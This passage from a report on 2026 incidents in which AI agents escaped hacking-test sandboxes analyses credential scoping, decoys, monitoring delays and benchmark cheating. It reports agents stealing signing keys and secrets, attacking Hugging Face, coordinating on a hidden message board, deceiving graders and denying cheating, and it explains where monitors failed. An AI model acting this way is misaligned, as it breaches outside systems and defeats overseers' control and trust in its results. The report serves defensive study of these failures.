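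There is little other shared guidance. The Frontier Model Forum's report on managing cyber risk dates from February 2026, before the incidents became public. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, sets out risks and controls for outside evaluators with access to closed models, but it covers the wider testing arrangements rather than particular evaluation methods.

### Who should check when two organisations share the work?

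Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it had no internet access. This was false, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which controlled the network, knew that.

Irregular plans to document each exercise's set-up and assumptions and agree on them with its customers. That should help prevent misunderstandings, but the agreed document could still differ from how the machines are actually set up. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, yet its new practices leave the escape rehearsal to the evaluation partner, which is the one working to a deadline.

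It is better for both the contractor and the developer to test the network. The contractor should go first because it knows which machines exist and how they connect. The developer should then run its own connection test from inside the environment, and supply the model only if both results match the agreed design. The developer is well placed to insist on this because the model normally runs on its servers, and no run can start without the model. If the network changes, both should test again.

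Letting developers veto an evaluator's sandbox would give them some power over evaluators who are supposed to be independent of them. A developer that disliked an evaluator could keep finding fault with its sandbox indefinitely. Allowing a veto only when the sandbox fails a fixed, published connection test would reduce that risk, and a third party could run the test if the two sides don't trust each other. For a government evaluator such as AISI, which chooses its own test conditions, third-party testing may be the only arrangement that both sides accept.

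Developers and outside testers also need to agree how quickly they will tell each other about a failure. A developer that learns of an escape within the hour can cut off the same model in every other test still running. OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and from AISI on 3 August, six days after AISI stopped its runs. In August, OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, isolation and stop conditions with outside testers, and to set clearer rules for reporting incidents.

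## How should credentials be scoped when an agent may misuse them?

Credential scoping limits what an agent can do on the systems that egress controls let it reach. Evaluators should assume that an agent will find every credential in its sandbox and try each one on every system it can reach, because hacking tasks often require this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which agencies from four other countries co-wrote, advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access. It warns that intruders can steal keys that never change or that several agents share, and in an evaluation the agent itself may steal them.

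### Six limits on a credential

| Limit | A narrow setting | OpenAI's shared package credential |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Download packages, but not upload or change them | Agents could also leave files |
| Reachable resources | One package store with no internet connection | One package proxy with its own internet connection |
| Runs sharing it | One | Many training and evaluation jobs |
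| Lifetime | No longer than the run | In use from May until early July |
| Spending limit | A hard cap on what it can buy | Not reported |
| Speed of revocation | Seconds, without stopping other runs | OpenAI removed it from new jobs about nine days after agents first used it to gain administrator access |

A spending limit matters for credentials that can be used to spend money, such as a model key or a cloud account. A billing alert does not cap spending, because charges can continue until somebody acts on it.

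Revoking a credential may not cut off access immediately. Many services issue signed tokens, which other programs can check without contacting the issuer. Packt's *Managing tokens* explains that a program may therefore keep accepting a token after its session has ended, until the token expires. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from NIST, the US standards body, bases the recommended token lifetime partly on whether a service can revoke tokens and detect theft. It also recommends that each token specify which service it is for and what it allows.

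AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends giving an agent separate credentials for each task, with each credential lasting 15 to 60 minutes. It also recommends a limit on permissions that still applies if someone changes the agent's own policy. Conditions can also restrict a credential to certain regions, resources, times or networks. A credential that works only from the evaluator's network is useless to an outsider who receives a copy, but this condition does not restrain the agent, which is already on that network.

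AWS also warns against granting more permissions whenever an agent gets an access error. Evaluators may be especially tempted to do this, because a missing permission can make a capable model fail a task.

### An illustrative calculation

If 500 runs share one credential that is valid for 720 hours (30 days), any of them could use it at any time in that period, which gives 500 × 720 = 360,000 run-hours of possible use. Giving each run its own two-hour credential reduces the total to 500 × 2 = 1,000 run-hours. A leak of one of these credentials exposes only 2 run-hours, compared with 360,000 for the shared credential.

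The shorter lifetime accounts for the entire drop from 360,000 to 1,000 run-hours. Giving each run its own credential matters when one leaks, but the figure of 2 run-hours assumes that only one run can use the leaked credential. OpenAI's agents posted credentials on a message board that hundreds of other agents could read. If all 500 runs obtained the same two-hour credential and the service accepted it from any of them, the exposure would again be 1,000 run-hours.

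A service can bind each credential to one client so that copies don't work elsewhere. IDPro, an association of identity specialists, suggests short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens of this kind for organisations not ready for real-time revocation.

A two-hour lifetime may also be too short. Anthropic's incident runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, and a 34-hour run would need 17 two-hour credentials in a row. If the agent can request each new credential itself, expiry hardly limits it. A program outside the sandbox should handle renewals and refuse them once the run has ended or a monitor has raised an alarm.

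The calculation's biggest omission is what each credential permits. An agent may do little harm in 360,000 run-hours with a credential that can only download public packages, but it can do a great deal in minutes with an administrator's credential. On 26 June, OpenAI's agents created an administrator account on the package proxy 13 minutes after they started using the flaw that gave them an administrator's token. Even a 15-minute token would have lasted long enough, and the new account would have remained after the token expired. Run-hours are therefore useful mainly for comparing credentials with the same permissions.

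### One identity per run

Evaluation software can create a separate identity for each run and delete it when the run ends. Staff can then trace logged actions to a specific run and cut off that run without interrupting the others. If runs share a credential, staff can't revoke a misbehaving agent's access without disconnecting every other run that uses it.

On AWS, giving each type of agent its own role can still leave an agent with permissions that a particular run doesn't need. AWS notes that an agent on its agent hosting service uses the same role for everything it does. The evaluator can instead issue temporary credentials for each run, with an extra policy that removes the unneeded permissions. AWS's security maturity scale places a dedicated role for each agent at the second level and short-lived credentials with such policies at the third.

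Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that NIST has asked whether an agent's identity should persist or be specific to a task. For evaluations, task-specific identities are better, because a run has a definite end and the agent doesn't need access afterwards.

Many companies still depend on stored keys. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), which draws on thousands of organisations that use the company's monitoring products, found that 30% of AWS users with an active access key had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. Build pipelines are moving to temporary credentials faster. Among organisations that connect GitHub's pipelines to AWS, 54% now use only temporary credentials, up from 37% in 2024. The figures are 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Microsoft's Azure. This record shows that temporary credentials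 are practical and that old keys tend to stay in use unless someone removes them, although these organisations are not a sample of AI evaluators.

### Keeping stronger credentials away from the agent

High-risk evaluations should run in a separate cloud account that holds no other project's data or secrets. Such an account would have held far fewer than the 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read on 19 July.

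AWS lets a company group its accounts into an organisation and set limits across them. Datadog found that 96% of the organisations it studied use this feature, but only 55% restrict access to trusted accounts or networks, and most of those do so separately for individual resources. Just 2.3% use the main organisation-wide policy for it. Datadog also found that 14% run machines in the account that manages all the others, where one compromised machine could endanger the entire organisation.

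The evaluator also has to block the sandbox's access to the cloud metadata service, which OpenAI's agents used to obtain temporary credentials from Hugging Face's servers. AWS offers a stricter version of the service that requires a program to request a session token first. Tafani-Dereeper's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* reports that about half of the AWS machines in Datadog's data enforced this version in 2025. Requiring a token helps against an outsider who can only trick a server into forwarding a simple request. It does much less against an agent that can run its own commands on the machine, so blocking the service completely is safer.

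The model's access key should stay outside the sandbox, as Anthropic now requires of its testing partners. If the agent's software has to call the model from inside, a proxy can add the key after the request leaves. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a similar design for other tools, in which the program that runs them holds the real credentials and the model receives only decoys.

Keeping an API key in a proxy prevents the agent from copying it, but the agent can still make any request the proxy allows. The proxy should therefore accept requests only for the model under test and stop once spending reaches a fixed limit. Otherwise the agent could run up a large bill.

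### Why a narrow credential failed at OpenAI

OpenAI gave agents the shared package credential so that they could fetch software. Sharing it made the message board possible and made it harder to cut off individual runs. But a credential's limits also depend on the service that enforces them. A separate two-hour credential for each run would probably not have prevented the takeover of 26 June, because the proxy had a flaw that let an agent exchange an ordinary credential for an administrator's.

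The proxy could also use its own permissions on an agent's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this the "confused deputy" pattern, in which a user with few permissions gets a more powerful program to do something the user could not do directly. Narrowing the agents' credential would not have changed the proxy's own internet access.

Removing the credential did not solve the problem either. OpenAI took it out of new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents were back online on 8 July. The next day, agents obtained one-year tokens from the proxy without logging in. They failed to gain administrator access with them, so the permission limits held for a few more days.

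On 13 July, agents ran code on the proxy and stole the key it used to sign tokens, which meant they could make their own administrator token. Revoking tokens one at a time doesn't stop someone who can make more, as agents in another evaluation did six days later. The owner has to replace the signing key and stop accepting the old one. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend limiting how widely systems trust any one signing key. This would contain such a theft, but the thief would still control the proxy.

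Narrow permissions worked better in one part of the attack on Hugging Face. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took a server's temporary credentials and could read information about that server, but Hugging Face's systems denied its request for the cluster's secrets. Another agent took a different credential from a server and used it to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to the company's clusters. With that secret, the agent could list about 54 destinations. A credential that can read a secret also gives access to whatever that secret unlocks, so evaluators have to trace that further access when they decide whether a credential is narrow.

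### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake key or password that gives no useful access and raises an alarm when someone tries it. Security teams used them long before AI agents. *Breach Detection at Scale with AWS Honey Tokens* (Bourke and Grzelak, 2018) describes a system for planting large numbers of fake AWS keys. Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* reports an intrusion in which the attacker tested a decoy AWS key and the company contained the attack within minutes. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research environment.

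*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compared decoy keys with an ordinary repair. A small language model had to export protected records from a test service that leaked its real key. It succeeded in all 20 runs. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, it failed in all 20. When a decoy key replaced the real one, it also failed in all 20, but in 19 of them it used the decoy and lost its access. The decoy therefore added detection but prevented no more exports than the repair did.

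The placement of decoys also mattered. In two earlier sessions, a somewhat larger model ignored decoys placed near a real leaked key and took the real one. In another test, an agent doing legitimate work already had the correct key but used the decoy instead and was cut off. Ghifiardi therefore recommends temporary, narrow responses, such as blocking one agent for 15 minutes. The models he tested were far weaker than those in the July incidents, so his exact rates probably don't apply to frontier agents.

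Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has some evidence on stronger models. Its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) notes that decoys in the company's earlier tests could warn defenders before an agent's first critical action, but it also shows that an alarm achieves little without a response. With ordinary decoys in place, agents still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, 41 of them within five minutes. When Tracebit added lures such as fake reports and pointless decryption work, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs. OpenAI's Astra model still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs with the lures, and Tracebit has found more capable models harder to deceive. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that attacking agents can recognise decoy systems and avoid them.

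Lures like these would spoil a capability test, because the result would partly reflect how easily the model gets distracted. Astra took an average of 81 minutes with them, compared with 9 without. Even a simple decoy is a problem inside an exercise, because the agent is supposed to try the credentials it finds. Decoys belong on systems outside the exercise, such as the host machine or the package service, where no run has a good reason to use them.

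### Credentials that strangers have exposed

Evaluators can't limit or revoke credentials that other people have exposed in public, but the sites hosting those credentials can scan for them. A site can block an upload that contains something resembling a key, warn the owner, or alert the company that issued the key. The issuer can then check whether the key works and revoke it without waiting for the owner. This helps because owners often delete the public copy of a key without revoking it.

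In the tests with planted keys, AWS took anywhere from seconds to hours to restrict them automatically, and hours is much too slow. Revoking a key may also break the owner's software, and frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings. The newsletter tl;dr sec reports that GitHub cut confirmed false positives from its AI-based scanning by 75%, partly by checking how the surrounding code uses a suspected credential.

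Hugging Face was unusually well placed to stop OpenAI's agents from using the 14 exposed tokens. It had issued the tokens and hosted the dataset that contained them, so it could have found and revoked them without another company's help. The credential that agents found in an archive of pasted text was harder to deal with, because someone had to recognise it on one company's site and report it to another. Scanning also misses credentials that circulate privately, and it is less reliable for passwords that have no recognisable format.

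Egress control has to cover credentials the evaluator didn't issue. An agent can't use a stranger's credential on a service it can't reach, directly or through a proxy. A list of approved sites leaves a gap, because an exposed credential for one of those sites gives the agent the owner's permissions there. If an evaluator allows GitHub for downloads, for example, a stranger's token may let the agent upload files too.

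A filtering proxy could close much of this gap by removing login details from the agent's requests, so that the agent has only the access of an anonymous visitor. The proxy would need to read encrypted traffic, and the agent must have no way around it. For tasks that require a login, the proxy could add a narrow credential that the evaluator controls and reject any other credential.

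## Would monitoring have stopped these runs in time?

In 2026, monitoring did not stop any of the known incidents before agents reached systems outside the test. AISI and OpenAI received alerts that eventually led them to stop their runs. Anthropic learned of its incidents only by searching transcripts long after the agents had finished.

### How long detection took

| Incident | First out-of-scope access | First alert | Stop | Who noticed |
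|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, first way out | 26 May | Late May, with further alerts on 27 June and 5 July | Proxy taken offline on 5 July; cyber tests resumed on 7 July | An internal team, then OpenAI's monitoring tools |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | 8 July | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July; new runs fully blocked by 20 July | OpenAI's security monitoring; Hugging Face had detected the intrusion separately |
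| AISI | 25 July | Morning of 28 July | Within about an hour of the alert | AISI's security team |
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | None reported during the run | The agent used up its token budget | Anthropic, in August |
| Anthropic, the three other incidents | Before 24 July | None reported during the runs | The runs ended without intervention | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Google | May | None reported during the runs | Gemini stopped by itself, according to Google | Irregular, which told Google in late July |

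OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents on 20 July, 12 days after they regained internet access and 55 days after they first got out through the package proxy. The count could start earlier, on 13 May, when an agent with permitted web access tried a stranger's exposed Hugging Face token.

AISI took about three days to notice its agents' behaviour but then acted quickly. The evaluation team began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert and soon found a malicious change proposed to a real public project that was clearly not part of the exercise.

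The alert was partly due to luck. AISI had only general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving through the Tor network. If GitHub had let the agent sign up over an ordinary connection, AISI might not have noticed anything until much later.

OpenAI was much slower to act on its 19 July alert, taking more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read the 956 stored secrets, took control of a host machine and replaced parts of the evaluation's infrastructure. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent also solved its assigned challenge three minutes before the shutdown began.

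How quickly a monitor must work depends on the attack. OpenAI's agents were back online for more than three days before they got anything out of Hugging Face's production systems, so a response as quick as AISI's would have prevented that intrusion if an alert had come on the first or second day. Mythos 5's malicious package left far less time, because outside systems installed it within an hour. Only a monitor that blocked the upload could have guaranteed that those systems didn't install it.

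### Why the alert of 27 June did not end the evaluation

On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring flagged network scanning, which responders traced to agents misusing the package proxy. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

OpenAI has not explained that advice. It is writing a list of behaviours that require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between runs, and clarifying who may decide to pause an activity. These planned reforms suggest that on 27 June the on-call staff probably had no rule that classed what they had found as serious enough to stop a test. Scanning a network is also normal in a hacking exercise, so the alert would have looked less alarming.

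Different people also knew about different parts of what had happened, and the leaders who handled the next incident did not know about the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents. Security teams are familiar with network scanning, but it may take an alignment researcher to see why it matters that agents leave notes for each other.

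In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) count late May, 27 June and 5 July as missed chances. The first two are the clearer failures, because OpenAI did act on 5 July. However, it resumed cyber tests two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing together.

Ending the run on 27 June would not have been enough to prevent the July attack, because the proxy's other flaws would have remained for the next run. It would have helped if OpenAI had also kept its cyber tests off while it investigated.

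### What each kind of monitoring can see

Network alerts come from traffic and system logs, so they don't depend on what the agent writes about itself. They can also reveal an open connection that nobody knew about. But they show little about what an agent is doing on a permitted site. An encrypted connection to GitHub may look much the same whether the agent is downloading a tool or posting malware.

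Reviewing transcripts after a run gives a much fuller account of it but comes too late to stop it. The review still helps evaluators find out whom to warn. After its alert, AISI checked all 122 runs (212,840 messages) with automated screening followed by manual analysis, according to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*.

Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a developer reviewed a random 10% of its runs, it would have a 48% chance of missing all seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents, even with a perfect reviewer.

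A third approach is to monitor the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working out what to do next, which can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. OpenAI had long monitored reasoning in its internal coding tools but had paid less attention to research workloads, where the July attack began. When it reviewed one of the training runs behind its research model, it found that the model had increasingly probed systems outside its task. Monitoring that run closely might have given OpenAI a warning before the evaluation started.

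A model's written reasoning doesn't always include everything that influences the model. OpenAI found its agents "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive automated graders, but later models may be less open. Developers try not to reward or punish a model for its written reasoning because that could teach it to hide its plans. Anthropic discovered in the spring that it had accidentally rewarded or punished written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs.

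A live blocking monitor checks actions before they run and can stop them. Anthropic built one after the July incidents. It looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic uses a modified version in training, where a model might otherwise learn to get around the monitor.

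Anthropic now expects outside evaluators to monitor a model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously and to end any run that leaves its scope. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. Of the four approaches, only live blocking can prevent the first harmful action without waiting for a person, so its mistakes also affect a test most immediately.

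### Searching hundreds of millions of transcripts

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs but missed the set of transcripts that included the January incident. The company had relied on an AI agent to search because there were so many transcripts and the company wanted to disclose quickly.

The second search was much broader. It covered about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in a second stage. The search found the four known incidents again but no others as serious.

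This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has no other incident as obvious as the first four, but weaker evidence that it has no subtler ones. Anthropic already knew what the four looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again was an easy test. The search also used a Claude model to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

Anthropic had already found all four incidents before it began the huge transcript search that The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* presents as necessary to find them. The article is right about a more general problem, which is that a legal duty to report an incident usually begins when the company learns of it. Anthropic took about seven months to learn of the January case.

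### A rare event among a million runs

At the rate that Irregular reports, fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, even a good monitor produces mostly false alerts.

Suppose that exactly 1 run in 10,000 is bad. A monitor catches 95% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. In a million runs:

- 100 runs are bad, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 runs are good, and the monitor flags 9,999 of them.

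Staff would receive 10,094 alerts, and only about one in 106 would be real. The monitor would also miss five bad runs.

The 10,094 alerts are far more than a small team can read. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes automated monitoring of the company's internal AI use, which filters out likely false alarms and leaves researchers about 50 transcripts a week to review. At that pace, reviewing all the alerts would take almost four years.

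Filtering alerts through a second monitor can help a lot. If the second monitor had the same error rates as the first and checked only the flagged runs, about 90 real alerts and 100 false ones would remain, assuming the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. But monitors that run on the same model and read the same transcript will probably get many of the same cases wrong.

Live monitors need to be even more accurate because they check each run many times. AISI's runs averaged about 1,745 messages. If a monitor checked every message and its errors were independent, it could wrongly flag at most about one message in 174,000 to keep false alarms to 1% of good runs.

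Hacking tests make monitoring harder because the agent is supposed to attack things. It scans networks, steals passwords and runs malicious code, and existing monitors flag most of these actions even when the exercise permits them. If a monitor wrongly flagged half of the good runs instead of 1%, the same million runs would produce 499,950 false alerts alongside the 95 real ones.

A permitted attack and a real one often differ only in their target. The monitor therefore needs a list of the systems in scope, which Anthropic now tells evaluators to provide. Checking a target against that list is much easier than deciding whether an action looks malicious.

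If a test is meant to be sealed, a network monitor can follow an even simpler rule and flag every connection to the public internet, whatever the agent is trying to do. It should raise few false alarms, because any such connection is a violation. This rule would have suited Irregular's environments, and OpenAI's too if it had covered the package proxy's own connections. It would not work in a test like AISI's, where the agents were allowed to go online.

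Bad runs aren't always rare, however. In AISI's test, 10 of the 122 runs went out of scope. A monitor with the same 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate would have produced nine or ten correct alerts and about one false one. AISI's staff could easily have handled that many, so the rarity of bad runs doesn't explain why they had no purpose-built monitor.

### How much confidence do newer monitors deserve?

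OpenAI and Anthropic have since tested newer monitors on records of their incidents and found that most would have flagged or blocked the dangerous behaviour, although one of Anthropic's would have missed a case. But the developers already knew what had gone wrong, and a monitor that recognises last summer's attacks may not recognise a new kind. The tests also don't measure how many false alarms the monitors would raise in a million ordinary runs.

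An outside review published in October is less reassuring. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Their best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

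They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They assessed the risk of catastrophe, mostly from Anthropic's own use of its models, so the review doesn't directly measure how well monitors work in hacking tests.

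Still, it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the retrospective tests. Those tests cover a few known incidents, while the reviewers considered whether Anthropic would notice problems it had not yet seen. Earlier in the year, a METR employee had also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

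### From an alert to a shutdown

A monitor achieves little if people dismiss its alerts. Anthropic found that reviewers in its training programme had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

OpenAI's system for monitoring reasoning aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is surfaced, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. OpenAI now expects the paged teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the evaluation continued even though responders had confirmed that something unusual was happening.

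The rule might have made a large difference on 19 July. If notifying staff and investigating had each taken the full 30 minutes, the runs would have paused by 13:03 UTC, 100 minutes before agents read the stored secrets. But the rule might not have applied, because a security tool raised that alert and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its reasoning monitoring.

Half an hour can still be too long once an attack is well under way. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after the file-disclosure attack first worked. The alert has to come earlier, when an agent first reaches the internet or tries to break out.

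Frequent false alarms would also make the rule harder to follow, because staff who had to pause important work several times a day would be tempted to declare alerts false too quickly. Paging people only for the most severe alerts reduces this temptation, but an automated system then has to identify those alerts.

Ending suspicious runs automatically, as Anthropic's new monitor does, avoids some of these problems. The evaluator can usually repeat a run interrupted by a false alarm, but nobody can undo an intrusion into another company's systems. OpenAI is working towards a similar automatic stop for cases where paged staff do not respond quickly.

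OpenAI also needs a better way to find everything it has to stop. It did not fully block new ExploitGym runs until 20 July, and it reported the whole family of research models shut down by 23 July. It then found another version of the model still in use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert. In August the company was developing tools to let responders halt evaluations across the organisation by workload, agent type or task.

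## Can an evaluation be closed off and still measure hacking ability?

Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested offline may look less dangerous than it is. AISI and Irregular both give this as a reason for live access.

A model might fail a test in a sealed sandbox only because it can't read about a newly published flaw and download a tool to exploit it. Its developer might then choose safeguards that are too weak for a model that could break into a company with internet access. Dan Lahav, chief executive of Irregular, says in Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) that testers need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario".

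*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested a hacking agent on older capture-the-flag tasks with and without web search. The agent solved 12.59% of the tasks without search and 24.07% with it. Human competitors also start by searching, and the paper argues that switching search off prevents a proper test of what an agent can do.

But the logs contained 71 attempts to cheat. The agent copied a flag from a public source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. In one case it installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags. Some of the higher score may reflect honest research, but the study doesn't show how much.

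### Looking up the answers

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the same problem in its own tests. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on an AI tool that searched CAISI's old evaluation transcripts for cheating. People checked every case of successful cheating it found. The tool may have missed others, so the percentages below are minimums.

| Benchmark | How agents cheated | Confirmed cases | Share of logs |
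|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found flags or walkthroughs online | 3 by GPT-5, 1 by o3 | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 2 by o3 | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the problem | 5 by o4-mini | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | Several models; no total given | 4.8% |

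Crashing the server, the most common kind of cheating, didn't need the internet, so sealing the network would not have stopped it. Limited access can also spoil a test. CAISI had opened the internet for the software-repair tasks so agents could install packages they needed, and o3 used it to read versions of the code that already contained the fix. A package store that holds only versions from before the fix would prevent this.

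A later study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found far more cheating. It gave 22 models web search and 23 Cybench tasks. An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked the transcripts, and a person settled the remaining disagreements. When the prompt did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) showed signs of cheating. Without those passes, the rate was 26.1%.

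The two studies measured different things. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a task's solution as cheating even if they could not confirm that the model found one. They also counted attempts to read answers from files in the sandbox.

The 15-point gap probably overstates how much cheating inflated the scores, because a model that looks up an answer might have solved the task anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks under the first prompt, 11 of them with signs of cheating. When given a short instruction to solve the tasks legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. Across the models, the clean pass rate rose to 36.0% under that instruction, which suggests the true inflation was about six points. The inflation could be much larger on tasks the model can't solve without cheating.

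Evaluators cannot rely on asking models whether they cheated. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Some searching is legitimate, however. CAISI judges it by whether the information would be available in the situation that the evaluation imitates. A real attacker can look up a published method for exploiting an old flaw, but can't look up a flaw that nobody has found yet. Internet access is therefore more of a problem when an evaluation tests whether an agent can find new flaws than when it tests whether the agent can exploit known ones.

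Many tests of the first kind reuse old flaws whose fixes are public. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent asked to repair an old flaw downloaded the official fix on its fourth action and then passed the test. Turning off its web tools would not have prevented this, because an agent can also download the fix from the command line. In another case, the agent found a very similar fix in the project's stored history.

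Live websites also change, which makes scores hard to compare over time. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) cites a web-search benchmark in which over half the tasks changed in some way within a year.

### What could replace the live internet?

The simplest substitute is to install tools and documentation in advance, but the choice of material can change the score a lot. In the patching study, an agent blocked the test attack in 18 of 25 C and C++ tasks, and in 23 when its prompt included instructions for building and testing the software. The instructions made little difference in two other languages, whose projects are usually built with standard commands.

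Restricting connections can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to hacking skill. In the same study, the researchers didn't know that the agent software sent each command to a second model for a safety check. Their proxy had no route to that model, so each command waited about two minutes before it ran. Such delays could cause an agent with a time limit to fail a task. Evaluators should therefore check for failed connections before attributing a failure to the model's lack of skill.

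Stored web pages let evaluators test every model on the same material, but the pages go out of date and never cover everything. A large store may also contain answers. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) suggests hiding random strings where an honest agent would have no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, the evaluator knows not to trust its score.

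Simulated services can imitate sites that respond to the agent, such as a code-sharing site or an email provider. They are useful for testing whether a model would attack outsiders, as AISI has done with GPT-6 Astra.

Servers simulated by a language model are less useful for measuring skill. The model may accept an attack that would fail on a real server, and the agent may notice that the replies are invented. Using real server software on a closed network avoids both problems, but this setup takes more work to build and still leaves out real people.

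Evaluators can also leave search on and use tasks whose answers are not yet online. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live hacking competitions, and the agents solved 6.3% of the tasks, compared with 14.4% on the older benchmark. The competition tasks may have been harder, so cheating may not explain the whole difference. New tasks make the score more trustworthy, but they don't contain an agent that is still online.

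Supervised live access for a few runs loses the least realism, but so few runs give a very rough score. If a model succeeds in three of ten runs, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. Close supervision also takes a lot of time, since some of the 2026 incident runs lasted more than 30 hours.

An evaluator could still check whether sealed tests understate a model's ability by running the same unpublished tasks sealed and, in a few supervised runs, with live access. No public study appears to have done this on a realistic cyber range. Lee and colleagues come closest, but their comparison used old tasks whose answers were online. It is plausible that sealed tests seriously understate the danger, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

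### Tasks that no model can solve

The choice of tasks affects containment as well as measurement. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

Of every 100 tasks discussed, 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks and 7 from the other 700. That is about 0.47 per unsolved task (93 ÷ 198) and 0.01 per other task (7 ÷ 700), so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

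OpenAI concludes that the difficulty of the tasks was a significant reason agents probed their sandboxes and found the message board. That is likely, but the figures don't prove it. Agents tend to work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more time to find the board, and OpenAI also found that participation rose with the amount of reasoning it allowed. Some agents may have found the board for another reason and then used it to discuss the tasks they needed help with.

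A better test would give agents solvable and broken versions of the same task at random, with the same time limit. Anthropic's reruns offer some support for OpenAI's explanation, because its research model, when allowed to quit, always did so after losing its target.

A task that no model has solved may still be possible. Evaluators need some tasks that are too hard for current models in order to measure better ones. Fortune reports that the experts who built ExploitGym suspected only a few of its tasks were impossible, so removing all 198 unsolved tasks would probably discard many useful ones.

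An evaluator can tell a hard task from a broken one by running a known solution and checking whether it earns full marks. Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation* describes a tool that does this automatically. A change to Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, once made many evaluations impossible. Developers would have noticed sooner if they had run the check after every change.

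The check requires a known solution, and it doesn't test the agent's instructions, because no model reads the prompt. It would probably have missed the fault in AISI's July test, where the instructions barred some agents from the network they needed. A person should compare the solution with the rules in the prompt. The evaluator should also make sure the target will stay online for the whole run, because one of Anthropic's incidents began after a target shut down.

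### Fictional names and instructions about scope

When Irregular checked its fictional company's name, it missed a real but little-known domain. The prompt gave the agents their target's internal addresses, but a few still went to the real site. Irregular now plans to check names again before each run, because people register new domains all the time.

An agent can also reach a real site whose name is only similar to the invented one, as happened in one case. Evaluators can reduce the risk by registering the invented domain themselves. They can also use an ending such as ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can open a public site there, but this makes it obvious that the company is invented. Neither measure would have protected the developers in AISI's incident, because the agent found them by searching for projects related to its task.

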